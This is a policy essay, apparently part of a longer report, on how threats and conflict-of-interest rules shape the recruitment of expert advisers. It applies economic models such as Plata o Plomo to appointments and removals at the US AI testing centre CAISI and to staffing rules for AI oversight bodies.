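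Government pressure may affect academics differently from abuse by strangers. Researchers at Arizona State University have surveyed US academics about self-censorship since January 2025, when the second Trump administration took office (Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*). Federal agencies fund much of the research at American universities, so an academic who keeps quiet about policy may be protecting a laboratory's funding rather than avoiding insults.

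### Media work and government posts

None of these results measures how often experts refuse government posts because of threats. Marcinkowski and colleagues, for example, asked about willingness to speak in the news media, online and at events, but someone who avoids all three might still advise a regulator.

The two decisions differ in what they require of an expert. She can turn down one interview and accept the next, but a seat on an FDA committee can last for years and involves repeated financial disclosure. She might refuse the seat because she would have to give up consulting work, even if nobody had ever threatened her. A staff adviser, however, may rarely need to appear in public, so that job could suit a scientist who no longer wants to give interviews.

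Responding to the *Nature* survey, Melinda Mills, a sociologist at the University of Oxford, said that she and her colleagues, who had produced evidence and given advice during the pandemic, had received death threats and other threats that affected their "willingness to contribute". Susan Michie, of University College London, said that abuse had not stopped many of the women she knew from speaking to the media. She thought this was because they were well established or very committed, and she worried more about young women early in their careers. If she is right, threats could reduce the number of future advisers without driving out many current ones.

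Support from an employer also seems to matter. In the 2023 tobacco interviews, one participant said they had been able to continue because senior colleagues backed them, while another considered leaving the field because colleagues did not take the attacks seriously. NHTSA's public welcome for Cummings may have helped in the same way.

These findings come mostly from pandemic science and tobacco, so applying them to AI experts requires some caution. About 16 percent of the German respondents worked in engineering and technology. Life scientists felt more threatened than other respondents, probably because their work was central to the pandemic response. AI researchers might report less hostility in quiet periods and much more during a public dispute over a particular product.

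A regulator could measure refusals directly by recording everyone it approaches about a post, including people who decline before a formal offer, and asking those who decline why. It would learn more by comparing the refusal rate before and after a well-publicised attack on one of its advisers than by asking experts whether they would accept a hypothetical job. It would also need to check whether pay or conflict-of-interest rules had changed at the same time.

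## A formal model of bribes, threats and who takes the job

An agency that does not record refusals cannot count the experts put off by harassment. Economic theory can't count them either, but it can show which experts would stay away and why anyone would threaten an official. The most directly relevant model is in *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006). The title is Spanish for "silver or lead", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges. In the model, threats include smear campaigns and malicious lawsuits as well as violence.

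Older theories of political influence mostly assumed that interest groups offer rewards, which implied that an official who refuses money is safe from them. Di Tella told the economics site ProMarket that he knew good people in government who took no bribes but still could not deliver good regulation, because they worried about the consequences for themselves and their families. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) modeled threats alone and found that they can make honest and able leaders choose bad policies. The 2006 model adds bribes and the decision whether to take the job.

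### The order of moves

First, people decide whether to apply for a public post or work in the private sector, where their pay equals their ability. The agency hires the most able applicant. A pressure group then makes the new official a single offer that combines a bribe for doing the group a favour with a threat of punishment for refusing. The official accepts or refuses, and the group pays the bribe or carries out the punishment as promised.

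Suppose a safety agency wants to hire an engineer. The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for her case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Ability, measured by private pay | $170,000 |
| *w* | Worth of the public job without any pressure | $180,000 |
| *c* | Cost to the official of doing the favour, such as guilt or the risk of getting caught | $40,000 |
| γ | Probability that the official is able to accept | ½ |
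| π | Value of the favour to the group | Varies |
| *b* | Bribe | The group chooses |
| *p* | Harm the punishment would do to the official | The group chooses |
| *V* | What an applicant expects the job to be worth | Depends on *b* and *p* |

The $180,000 is a $150,000 salary plus the $30,000 that applicants would give up for the satisfaction of public service. The probability γ is below 1 because some officials are incorruptible or have a supervisor watching them.

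An official who is able to accept a bribe does so if *w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*, or *b* ≥ *c* − *p*. Each extra dollar of threatened harm therefore lowers the required bribe by a dollar. The group's expected profit is γ[π − βΦ(*b*)] − (1 − γ)ρΨ(*p*), where βΦ(*b*) is the cost of delivering a bribe of *b* and ρΨ(*p*) is the cost of carrying out a punishment of *p*. The functions Φ and Ψ rise with *b* and *p* respectively, and lower values of β and ρ make bribes and threats cheaper.

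### When the engineer declines

Suppose a bribe costs the group its face value, while each additional dollar of harm costs more to inflict than the last. In thousands of dollars, a punishment of *p* costs *p*²/40, so doing her $20,000 of harm costs the group $10,000. The group raises the threat to $20,000, the point at which another dollar of harm would cost it a dollar to inflict. It then needs to offer a bribe of only $20,000.

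The job is worth $160,000 to her whether she takes the bribe (180 + 20 − 40, in thousands of dollars) or refuses it (180 − 20). That is less than her private pay of $170,000, so she declines a job she would have accepted without the group.

The next table shows what happens as threats become cheaper.

| Cost of threats to the group | Bribe | Threat | *V*, the private pay of the ablest applicant | Smallest favour worth pursuing |
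|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats impossible | $40,000 | $0 | $180,000 | $40,000 |
| As above | $20,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 | $30,000 |
| One-third cheaper | $10,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $25,000 |
| Half the price | $0 | $40,000 | $140,000 | $20,000 |

Cheaper threats lower the skill of the person who takes the job and bring in groups with less at stake. Bribes alone don't harm recruitment in either way, because the group pays the official just enough to cover the cost of the deal, so the job is still worth $180,000.

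The group does nothing if the favour is worth less than the amount in the last column. It uses only threats if they are so cheap that replacing the last dollar of harm with a dollar of bribe would never save money. It uses only bribes if threats are unavailable, or if even the first dollar of harm costs more to inflict than it saves. In the standard version of the model, a small bribe or threat costs almost nothing, so a group that acts always uses both.

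Honest colleagues also protect her. The group has to carry out its threat only against officials who refuse, so threats cost it more when most officials refuse. If only a quarter of officials could accept a bribe, the group would threaten about $6,700 of harm, the job would be worth about $173,300 to her, and she would take it.

### Legal protection and higher pay

Dal Bó and colleagues also used the model to study immunity from prosecution. Immunity makes false accusations less painful for honest officials, but it makes corrupt officials harder to catch. Which effect matters more depends on the courts. In this version, a share θ of bribe-takers get caught and lose their salary and the bribe, and the courts throw out the same share of false accusations.

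This example uses the engineer's figures again, with a $20,000 threat of legal harassment and the whole $40,000 cost of a deal counted as guilt. If the courts catch no one (θ = 0), full immunity raises the bribe needed to corrupt her from $20,000 to $40,000. If they catch half of all bribe-takers, she would want $240,000 to run that risk, and full immunity lowers the bribe to $40,000. For a given threat, immunity raises the bribe only if θ is below *p*/(*w* + *c* + *p*), which is one in twelve here. Few countries with a functioning legal system would meet that condition.

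Immunity can still improve recruitment in countries with good courts, because groups that are already active use weaker threats. In a working-paper version, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2002) point out that such a country may have to choose between more capable officials and less corruption.

The paper's main example is Argentina's central bank, where one former president had faced 32 legal actions. During the banking crisis of 2002, the bank's new president asked for immunity for its directors, partly because he was struggling to recruit them. Congress refused, and he resigned. A former president of the bank said that 14 distinguished professionals had turned down the presidency, though they may have had reasons besides the legal risk, since the country's banks had collapsed. The bank had already tried a narrower protection, advancing staff the money for their legal defence, which helps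 innocent officials but still allows guilty ones to be prosecuted.

Paying the engineer $20,000 more would also get her to accept. But *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that higher pay for members of Italian municipal cabinets led to more criminal attacks on them. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, so criminals apparently turned to violence. This improvement came from incumbents changing their behavior rather than from better recruits, which is a reason for caution about the model's central claim that people choose jobs based on pay.

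### Does the model fit safety advisers?

The official in the model can grant the favour herself, but an adviser can only recommend it. If an adviser's recommendation changes the agency's decision one time in five, winning her over is worth a fifth as much to the group as winning over the official. A group that would press an official over a $30,000 favour would press an adviser only over a decision worth at least $150,000. That protects advisers on minor matters, but a recall of two million cars or a ban on menthol cigarettes is worth far more.

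*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently may be able to control a committee for nothing, even though many people have to be influenced. Suppose the outsider promises every member a large payment for casting the deciding vote in its favour. Each member then has a reason to vote that way, and if they all do, no single vote is decisive and the outsider owes nothing. FDA committees vote in public, which would make such a promise easier to keep, but there is no evidence that anyone has made one.

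The model fits the campaign against Mary Cummings less well, because it assumes one group that weighs costs against benefits and can call off the punishment, while enthusiasts act separately. If 2,000 strangers each spend a minute sending a message that does an adviser $10 worth of harm, she suffers $20,000 worth in total. Most of them would gain little from a weaker regulator, but a small gain is enough to justify a minute's effort.

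They also tend to punish an adviser for taking the job, whatever she does in it. The harm then appears on both sides of the acceptance condition and cancels out, so it gives her no reason to change her advice. But it still makes the job worth $160,000 to her, so she still declines. The model's prediction about recruitment therefore holds even without a calculating group, but its prediction about corrupted decisions then holds only if the abuse stops when she softens her criticism.

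Another limitation is that the model counts every accusation as a harm to the official. A true complaint about an adviser's shares also makes the post less attractive, but it is an advantage to deter people who want to hide a conflict of interest.

Some targets do not give in. In 2002 Colombia's FARC guerrillas demanded that 463 mayors resign. Within two months 222 had resigned and two were dead, but just over half had not resigned, despite a threat much worse than anything safety advisers normally face. In Argentina, congressman Gustavo Gutierrez was investigating a bank privatisation when a firm hired by the bank's buyer accused him of arms trafficking and money laundering. He asked to stand trial, and fourteen judges excused themselves before one took the case and dismissed all the charges.

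The model can allow for people who are less affected by threats by dividing the threat by a number *s*, the official's strength. With *s* = 4, a $20,000 threat costs the engineer only $5,000, and she takes the job. If strength varies from person to person, the agency will recruit partly for strength. It loses less skill than the table implies if stronger experts are as skilled as the rest. Surveys of scientists' withdrawal from public work don't measure whether strength and skill are related.

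### The cost of excluding a partial expert

The engineer an agency recruits might also mislead it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed adviser who wants a different decision than the person she advises does. She gives less detail than she has, for example by saying only that a risk is "high" or "low" when she knows the exact figure.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) uses a simpler version that can be applied to the engineer. A product's danger is an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agency wants its ruling to be as strict as the product is dangerous. The agency runs one test, which the product fails with a probability equal to its danger. The engineer runs another, and only she sees the result. The agency's best estimate of the danger is 0.25 if the product fails neither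 test, 0.5 if it fails one and 0.75 if it fails both. Whatever the agency's own test shows, the ruling is therefore 0.25 stricter if she reports a failure than if she reports a pass.

Suppose she dislikes the manufacturer and wants a ruling 0.1 stricter than the evidence supports. If the product passes both tests, an honest report produces a ruling of 0.25, and she would like 0.35. A false report would produce 0.5, which is further from what she wants, so she tells the truth. She would lie if her bias were above 0.125. With a bias of 0.2, for example, she would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.25.

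The table gives the average squared error of the agency's ruling. The substitute is an impartial engineer who gets the test result wrong one time in four.

| Adviser | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| Impartial substitute | 0.052 |
| Engineer with a bias of 0.1 | 0.042 |
| Engineer with a bias of 0.2, whom the agency ignores | 0.056 |
| Engineer with a bias of 0.2, whom the agency believes | 0.073 |

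Replacing the mildly biased engineer with the impartial substitute makes the error about a quarter larger. Replacing the strongly biased engineer is worthwhile, especially if the agency would have believed her. An agency that cannot tell which engineer it has, and would believe either, should choose the substitute only if the chance of strong bias is above about one in three. The model assumes that nobody can check the engineer's report, so an agency that can rerun her test has less to fear from bias.

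Harassment can cause the same loss as an overly strict conflict rule. If a $20,000 threat drives out the engineer and the most able remaining applicant takes the job, the error rises from 0.042 to 0.052. Unlike a conflict rule, the threat raises the error even when the engineer has no bias.

Adding a second adviser can make advisers less honest, because each report then moves the agency's ruling less and a biased adviser is less likely to overshoot by lying. With two equally well-informed advisers, the limit for honesty falls from 0.125 to 0.1. Migrow and colleagues suspect the opposite would happen if advisers cared about their reputations, because the agency could compare their reports. Advisers to regulators usually do care, but Durbin and Iyer (2009) showed in *Corruptible Advice* that an adviser who wants to look incorruptible may hesitate to report good news, even when it is true.

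This kind of bias, a wish for a stricter ruling than the facts justify, fits an adviser who owns shares in a rival better than one who has published an opinion. A scientist who has called a product dangerous may want exactly what the agency wants but expect the tests to go badly. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik showed in 2009 that an adviser who starts with a different belief from the decision-maker may work harder to find evidence that others can verify. Her advice is also especially informative when it goes against her known views, as Myers (1998) argued in *When biased advice is a good thing*. For example, NHTSA would have good reason to believe a longtime critic of Autopilot who said that a software fix worked.

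The best evidence on the trade-off between expertise and bias comes from grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers were better informed but also more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. She counted reviewers as close to a project if they had cited the applicant's work, and measured a project's quality by its later citations. Excluding the close reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). These reviewers favoured their own fields and no company was paying them, so the result is more relevant to advisers with published opinions than to advisers who own shares.

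## Appointments and removals at AI oversight bodies

The trade-off between expertise and bias is especially awkward in AI because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the few companies that build them. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, chose two such people for senior posts. Paul Christiano joined in 2024, despite a report that future colleagues had threatened to resign over his appointment. In April 2026, Collin Burns lost his post within days. Mary Cummings also worked on AI, but she advised an agency that can order recalls, whereas CAISI mostly tests models that companies submit voluntarily.

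Much of the record is news stories that quote anonymous officials. These stories are weaker evidence than the court findings on the menthol committee or the drug company emails about John Buse. In Burns's case, the anonymous account differs from the official one.

### A centre without a statute

The Biden administration created the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Congress has not made it permanent, although Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to do so, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can rename the centre, change its purpose or replace its head.

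The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving. Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 probationary NIST employees. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. The plan would have affected them regardless of their views on AI, and no available record shows that anyone designed it to remove critics. But Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting, also owned xAI, an AI company that, unlike its main competitors, had not worked with the institute.

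The institute survived, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. A few months earlier, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would stop working on bias and disinformation. Nobody had accused the specialists in those subjects of anything, but the change presumably left them with less to do there.

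### Paul Christiano and effective altruism

Christiano ran a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people want. He helped develop a now-standard method of training models on human ratings of their answers. After leaving in 2021, he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and started a project to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent.

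In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the institute. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. One source said that NIST had rushed him through the hiring process, and the choice reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary.

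VentureBeat called this an "internal crisis" but relied on "at least two" anonymous sources. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, and it cited no letter or named employee. The whole story could have come from two unhappy people, but a source inside NIST might also have asked the reporter to be vague to avoid being identified. Some staff probably objected, but there is little evidence of a wider revolt.

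Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the choice. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work that President Biden had ordered, including on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. This praise is more convincing for Christiano's experience in testing AI models than for his knowledge of weapons. Kaushik also thought that the order's tight deadlines justified quick hiring. But he sympathised with the scientists, who were used to "highly grounded" measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it would lead NIST's best people to leave.

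The reported objection was weak as an ethics complaint. Effective altruism is largely a moral view, and the appearance rule does not count moral views against an employee. Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover was a published opinion, not a financial tie.

His links to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institute was going to test, deserved more attention. He had worked for OpenAI and had been one of the first trustees of a trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. VentureBeat's account of the complaints mentions neither tie.

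If the report is right, the pressure came from inside the agency. Threatening to quit is a legitimate way for employees to object to a new colleague, and nobody seems to have threatened Christiano himself. Raimondo still made him the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. NIST said he would design and run tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. No available record shows that anyone resigned.

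Christiano kept a role in the government under President Trump and did not return to running his nonprofit until August 2026, after Kelly, Burns and Fall had gone. The administration evidently did not remove everyone with ties to effective altruism.

### Collin Burns's four days

The Commerce Department picked Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI in April 2026. The White House pushed him out after four days, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources* of Ian Duncan's report in *The Washington Post*. MeriTalk's account of the same report says officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A former official said Burns had given up company stock.

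The Commerce Department gave a different account to Mitchell, a reporter for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, saying it had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A new director might well spend his first four days on onboarding, and the selection of Fall does not explain why the department had changed its mind. Mitchell's story originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests she first thought he had joined it. The Associated Press later wrote that the centre had hired and fired a director within days. So it is fairly clear that Burns had the job and lost it. The claim that he lost it because of Anthropic depends on the *Post*'s unnamed sources, although the timing makes it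 plausible.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the government over its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Lawsuits followed, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

But relations were also improving. On 17 April, less than a week before Mitchell's story, the White House met Anthropic and called the talks "productive and constructive", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported. It was moving to give federal agencies access to Mythos, the company's powerful new model. Officials may have been willing to use Anthropic's software but not to let a former employee evaluate it.

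### Was the objection to Burns reasonable?

The objection was reasonable. As head of CAISI, Burns would have been responsible for evaluating the models of a company he had recently left, while that company was in a dispute with his new employer, the government. A favourable evaluation would have looked like loyalty to his former colleagues.

He would also have overseen tests of Anthropic's competitors. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their unreleased models, as Gold reported for CNN. They might have hesitated to show those models to someone who had just come from a rival.

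If he had kept shares in Anthropic, the criminal law on financial conflicts would probably have barred him from much of the job, since a damaging report on any leading developer could affect the value of the others. Giving up the stock would have solved the problem, and an ethics form or a record of the sale could confirm that he did.

The appearance rule would probably still have kept Burns out of Anthropic's tests for a year after he left the company, unless the department authorised him to take part. Mythos was the model that most worried officials that spring, so he would have missed some of the centre's most important work.

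However, the department should have considered all this before it chose him. His employer was no secret, and if the *Post*'s sources are right, the White House found out late. No available account says officials offered to have someone else supervise the Anthropic tests for a year. Burns's experience was also one of the best reasons to hire him, because he knew firsthand how two leading companies build their models. Fall had more experience running government science. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, but none of the reports on his appointment mentions work at an AI company.

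It is not known whether the White House would have objected to a recent employee of a company it was on better terms with. Christiano's later career offers a partial comparison. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. The foundation announced that, as a senior technical adviser to the government, he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described the government job in the past tense, so it is unclear how long he kept it.

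A serving director has a stronger tie to a company than a former employee, yet recusal was apparently enough for Christiano. An adviser who stays out of model evaluations can still be useful on other subjects, whereas the head of a testing centre cannot. The comparison suggests the government was willing to use milder remedies for AI experts, but does not prove a double standard.

The *Post* reported that the pressure on Burns came from the White House. No available source reports that competitors, trade groups or enthusiasts asked for his removal. Amazon raised concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but they were about the safety of Anthropic's AI, not about anyone at CAISI.

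### Chris Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but did not explain the circumstances, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head.

A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary and that it expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks" (Axios' *Scoop*). But in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director", without calling him an interim choice, and by early November it still had not named a permanent head.

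His resignation followed another dispute about Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's newest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the remark in its report on Fall.

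If Anthropic described their view correctly, Fall's staff were vouching for a company that his department had just restricted. That could have caused friction, or it could equally have helped the department by giving it a reason to lift the controls. No available record shows that anyone pushed Fall out, and he may have left for personal reasons.

### The halt to published evaluations

Officials can also restrict a safety unit's work without dismissing anyone. On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. The Standing, a website critical of the administration, summarised the story in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations*. According to the summary, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop releasing its assessments after it had published more than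 40.

The administration had a security argument, since a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help criminals choose their tools, especially if it came out before the developer had fixed the problem. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order telling the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring such abilities in AI models.

This does not justify withholding everything. CAISI's published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised those reports in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Releasing a summary and keeping the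 dangerous details secret would meet most of both sides' concerns.

The halt also removed one of the best safeguards against a biased director. If CAISI had published its methods and results, competitors and outside researchers could have checked whether Burns was treating Anthropic more leniently than other companies. When results are secret, people have to rely on the director's reputation, so the director's past employer matters more.

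### Closer ties to the White House

In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still at the centre. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name the office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The request is credible because two informed sources described it, but their accounts do not establish how much the centre's work has changed.

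Critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such institutions.

Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In March 2024, the Senate majority leader announced the institute's first congressional funding, "up to $10 million" to set it up, so its budget has hardly grown while AI has advanced greatly.

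Even an independent unit is of little use if decision-makers ignore it. The main drawback of the new arrangement is that it is informal. With an official reporting line, Congress could ask who had seen a draft report and what they had changed. An informal request to soften a finding may leave no record, and an acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time to resist it.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is another reason not to blame the centre's troubles on an industry campaign. The company may have wanted a well-informed federal tester rather than sudden export controls like those imposed on Anthropic, or hoped that a government test would reassure customers. Neither motive would make a larger budget a bad idea. But a company can want a well-funded tester without wanting an independent one, and support for publishing critical results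 would be better evidence that OpenAI wants independence.

It is also unclear who in the White House will be in charge. In October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

Cairncross then lost his own job in November. Two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, Trump's new chief of staff, had pushed him out, and one said Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials". Other sources described the departure as amicable (Hanson 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). The reported objection to Cairncross was about competence, unlike the one to Burns, and the administration replaced him with someone who had relevant experience, Pentagon chief information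 officer Kirsten Davies. Cairncross had helped to stop CAISI from publishing, but no available report says whether that policy will change after his departure.

### Accusations against people outside government

AI critics and their funders have faced accusations much like those against advisers. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's lead adviser on AI, attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that a few rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, *Fortune*).

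Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. By her count, a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism had spent more than $1 billion on work related to the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

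It is fair to ask who pays for an advocacy group, and a few donors can make a cause more prominent. But Sacks's conclusion about public opinion doesn't follow from the poll he cited, in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much American donors spend. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. Open Philanthropy said that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks. It has also paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that it isn't trying to turn people against AI.

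Valerie Wirtschafter said on a Brookings podcast that Sacks had also spent months accusing Anthropic of using scare stories to win regulations that would favour it. No available source connects him to Burns's removal. He did not call for anyone's dismissal when he attacked the donors, and public criticism of a billionaire's spending is not intimidation. But Sacks was one of the main architects of the administration's AI policy, so a researcher with an Open Philanthropy grant could reasonably have wondered whether the grant would count against her if she applied for a federal job.

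The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government documents to examine Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. It reported that he had used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and some people called these ties a conflict of interest.

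The documents are better evidence than an anonymous tip, but the financial link is indirect. An adviser whose former employer received a donation does not gain when the donor's other investments rise in value. The appearance rule also does not automatically cover companies in which a recent employer's donors have invested. The accusation would be much stronger if the staff had owned Anthropic shares, or if the investor had paid them while they were in government.

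Sacks has since become an adviser himself, leaving his White House job in early 2026 to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump has commissioned a report from the council on the risks of AI. Sacks's views should not disqualify him, for the same reason that Christiano's should not have. Whether his investments should disqualify him depends on what he and his firm own and how directly the report could affect it. For balance, the council also needs members who take the risks more seriously than he does.

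## Staffing rules for AI oversight bodies

Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic. Other AI oversight bodies will also have candidates from AI companies, and some will have a large financial stake in their former employers, because these companies pay partly in stock. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI employees' vested (fully earned) stock was often worth millions of dollars. From at least 2017, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened to take back the stock of anyone who refused. OpenAI later said it would leave vested stock alone and release people from the promise. An oversight body should still ask every recruit about such agreements, because a form that covers only money would miss them.

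Company money also reaches outside evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that tests AI models, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, but when an oversight body hires a tester from a nonprofit, much of her past salary may still be traceable to the companies she will review.

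Public bodies will also have to compete for these people. In September 2026 Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI from inside the companies that build it (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's investment alone would average at least $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's budget.

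Experts without company ties have often taken a public position on AI's risks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, has testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI, systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI still chose Apollo in November 2026 as one of four groups to assess its models. A regulator that treated such testimony as a conflict of interest would be stricter than OpenAI was.

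### Rules for experts with company ties

Divestment works best for a candidate who can easily sell her stock. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and nobody can sell unvested stock, which the company has promised but not yet handed over, so she would have to give it up. Burns reportedly gave up his stock and lost the job anyway, so an agency should settle every other objection before it asks a candidate to do the same. Opponents can still hint that she kept some shares, and the best answer is a dated record of the sale.

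An adviser who sells shares in a company can still have a conflict of interest through relatives or career plans. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, a co-founder. She then offers him a well-paid job while he is testing the company's model. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members evaluate AI systems. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. US conflict-of-interest rules already cover prospective employers.

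An adviser recused only from one company's reviews can still work on other companies' models, but the agency loses her help with the company she knows best. Paul Christiano accepted a broader recusal when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. A company can also cause a recusal deliberately by offering a job to a tester it fears, because she would have to step aside while she considered it. Staff should therefore report offers immediately, and a tester who turns one down should be able to return to the review the same day.

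A waiting period after leaving a company is easy to check. Congress imposed one of 18 months on the FDA's tobacco advisers, and the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "cool off periods" for outside assessors. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, lists an August 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 and a June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An engineer who left OpenAI when GPT-5 came out and then waited a year would return to test models she had never worked on. A campaign could exploit the rule by asking for a longer wait, or by asking that the rule also cover former employees of advocacy groups, which would sound even-handed but remove mostly critics.

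A conflict-of-interest waiver lets an agency keep an expert, but opponents can quote it as an admission of the conflict. The menthol case suggests that denying a real conflict hurts an agency more than granting a waiver. An AI oversight body would probably need waivers more often than the FDA's opioid-related committees, and if it granted them to everyone, the conflict rule would have little effect.

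The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, has a role called "invited specialist" for experts with a conflict of interest. These experts share their knowledge but take no part in the final evaluation. In a note on one meeting, IARC recorded that they did not chair the meeting or any subgroup. IARC also admits observers with relevant scientific credentials, who must declare their interests.

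This approach loses the least expertise and would suit AI well. A developer's engineer can explain how a safeguard works while others decide whether it is good enough. But an agency may use the role to sideline critics, as the FDA did with Sidney Wolfe on the Yaz panel. Companies may also want more than a place in the discussion. In comments on the cancer agency's procedures, the ACC, the chemical trade group that had complained about Deborah Rice, asked the agency to consider experts "from all sectors" for the working groups that make the evaluations (ACC 2018). The ACC accepted that strict conflict rules should still apply. If the agency had enforced them, the change might have added useful knowledge without giving industry a vote.

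### Current rules at CAISI and the EU panel

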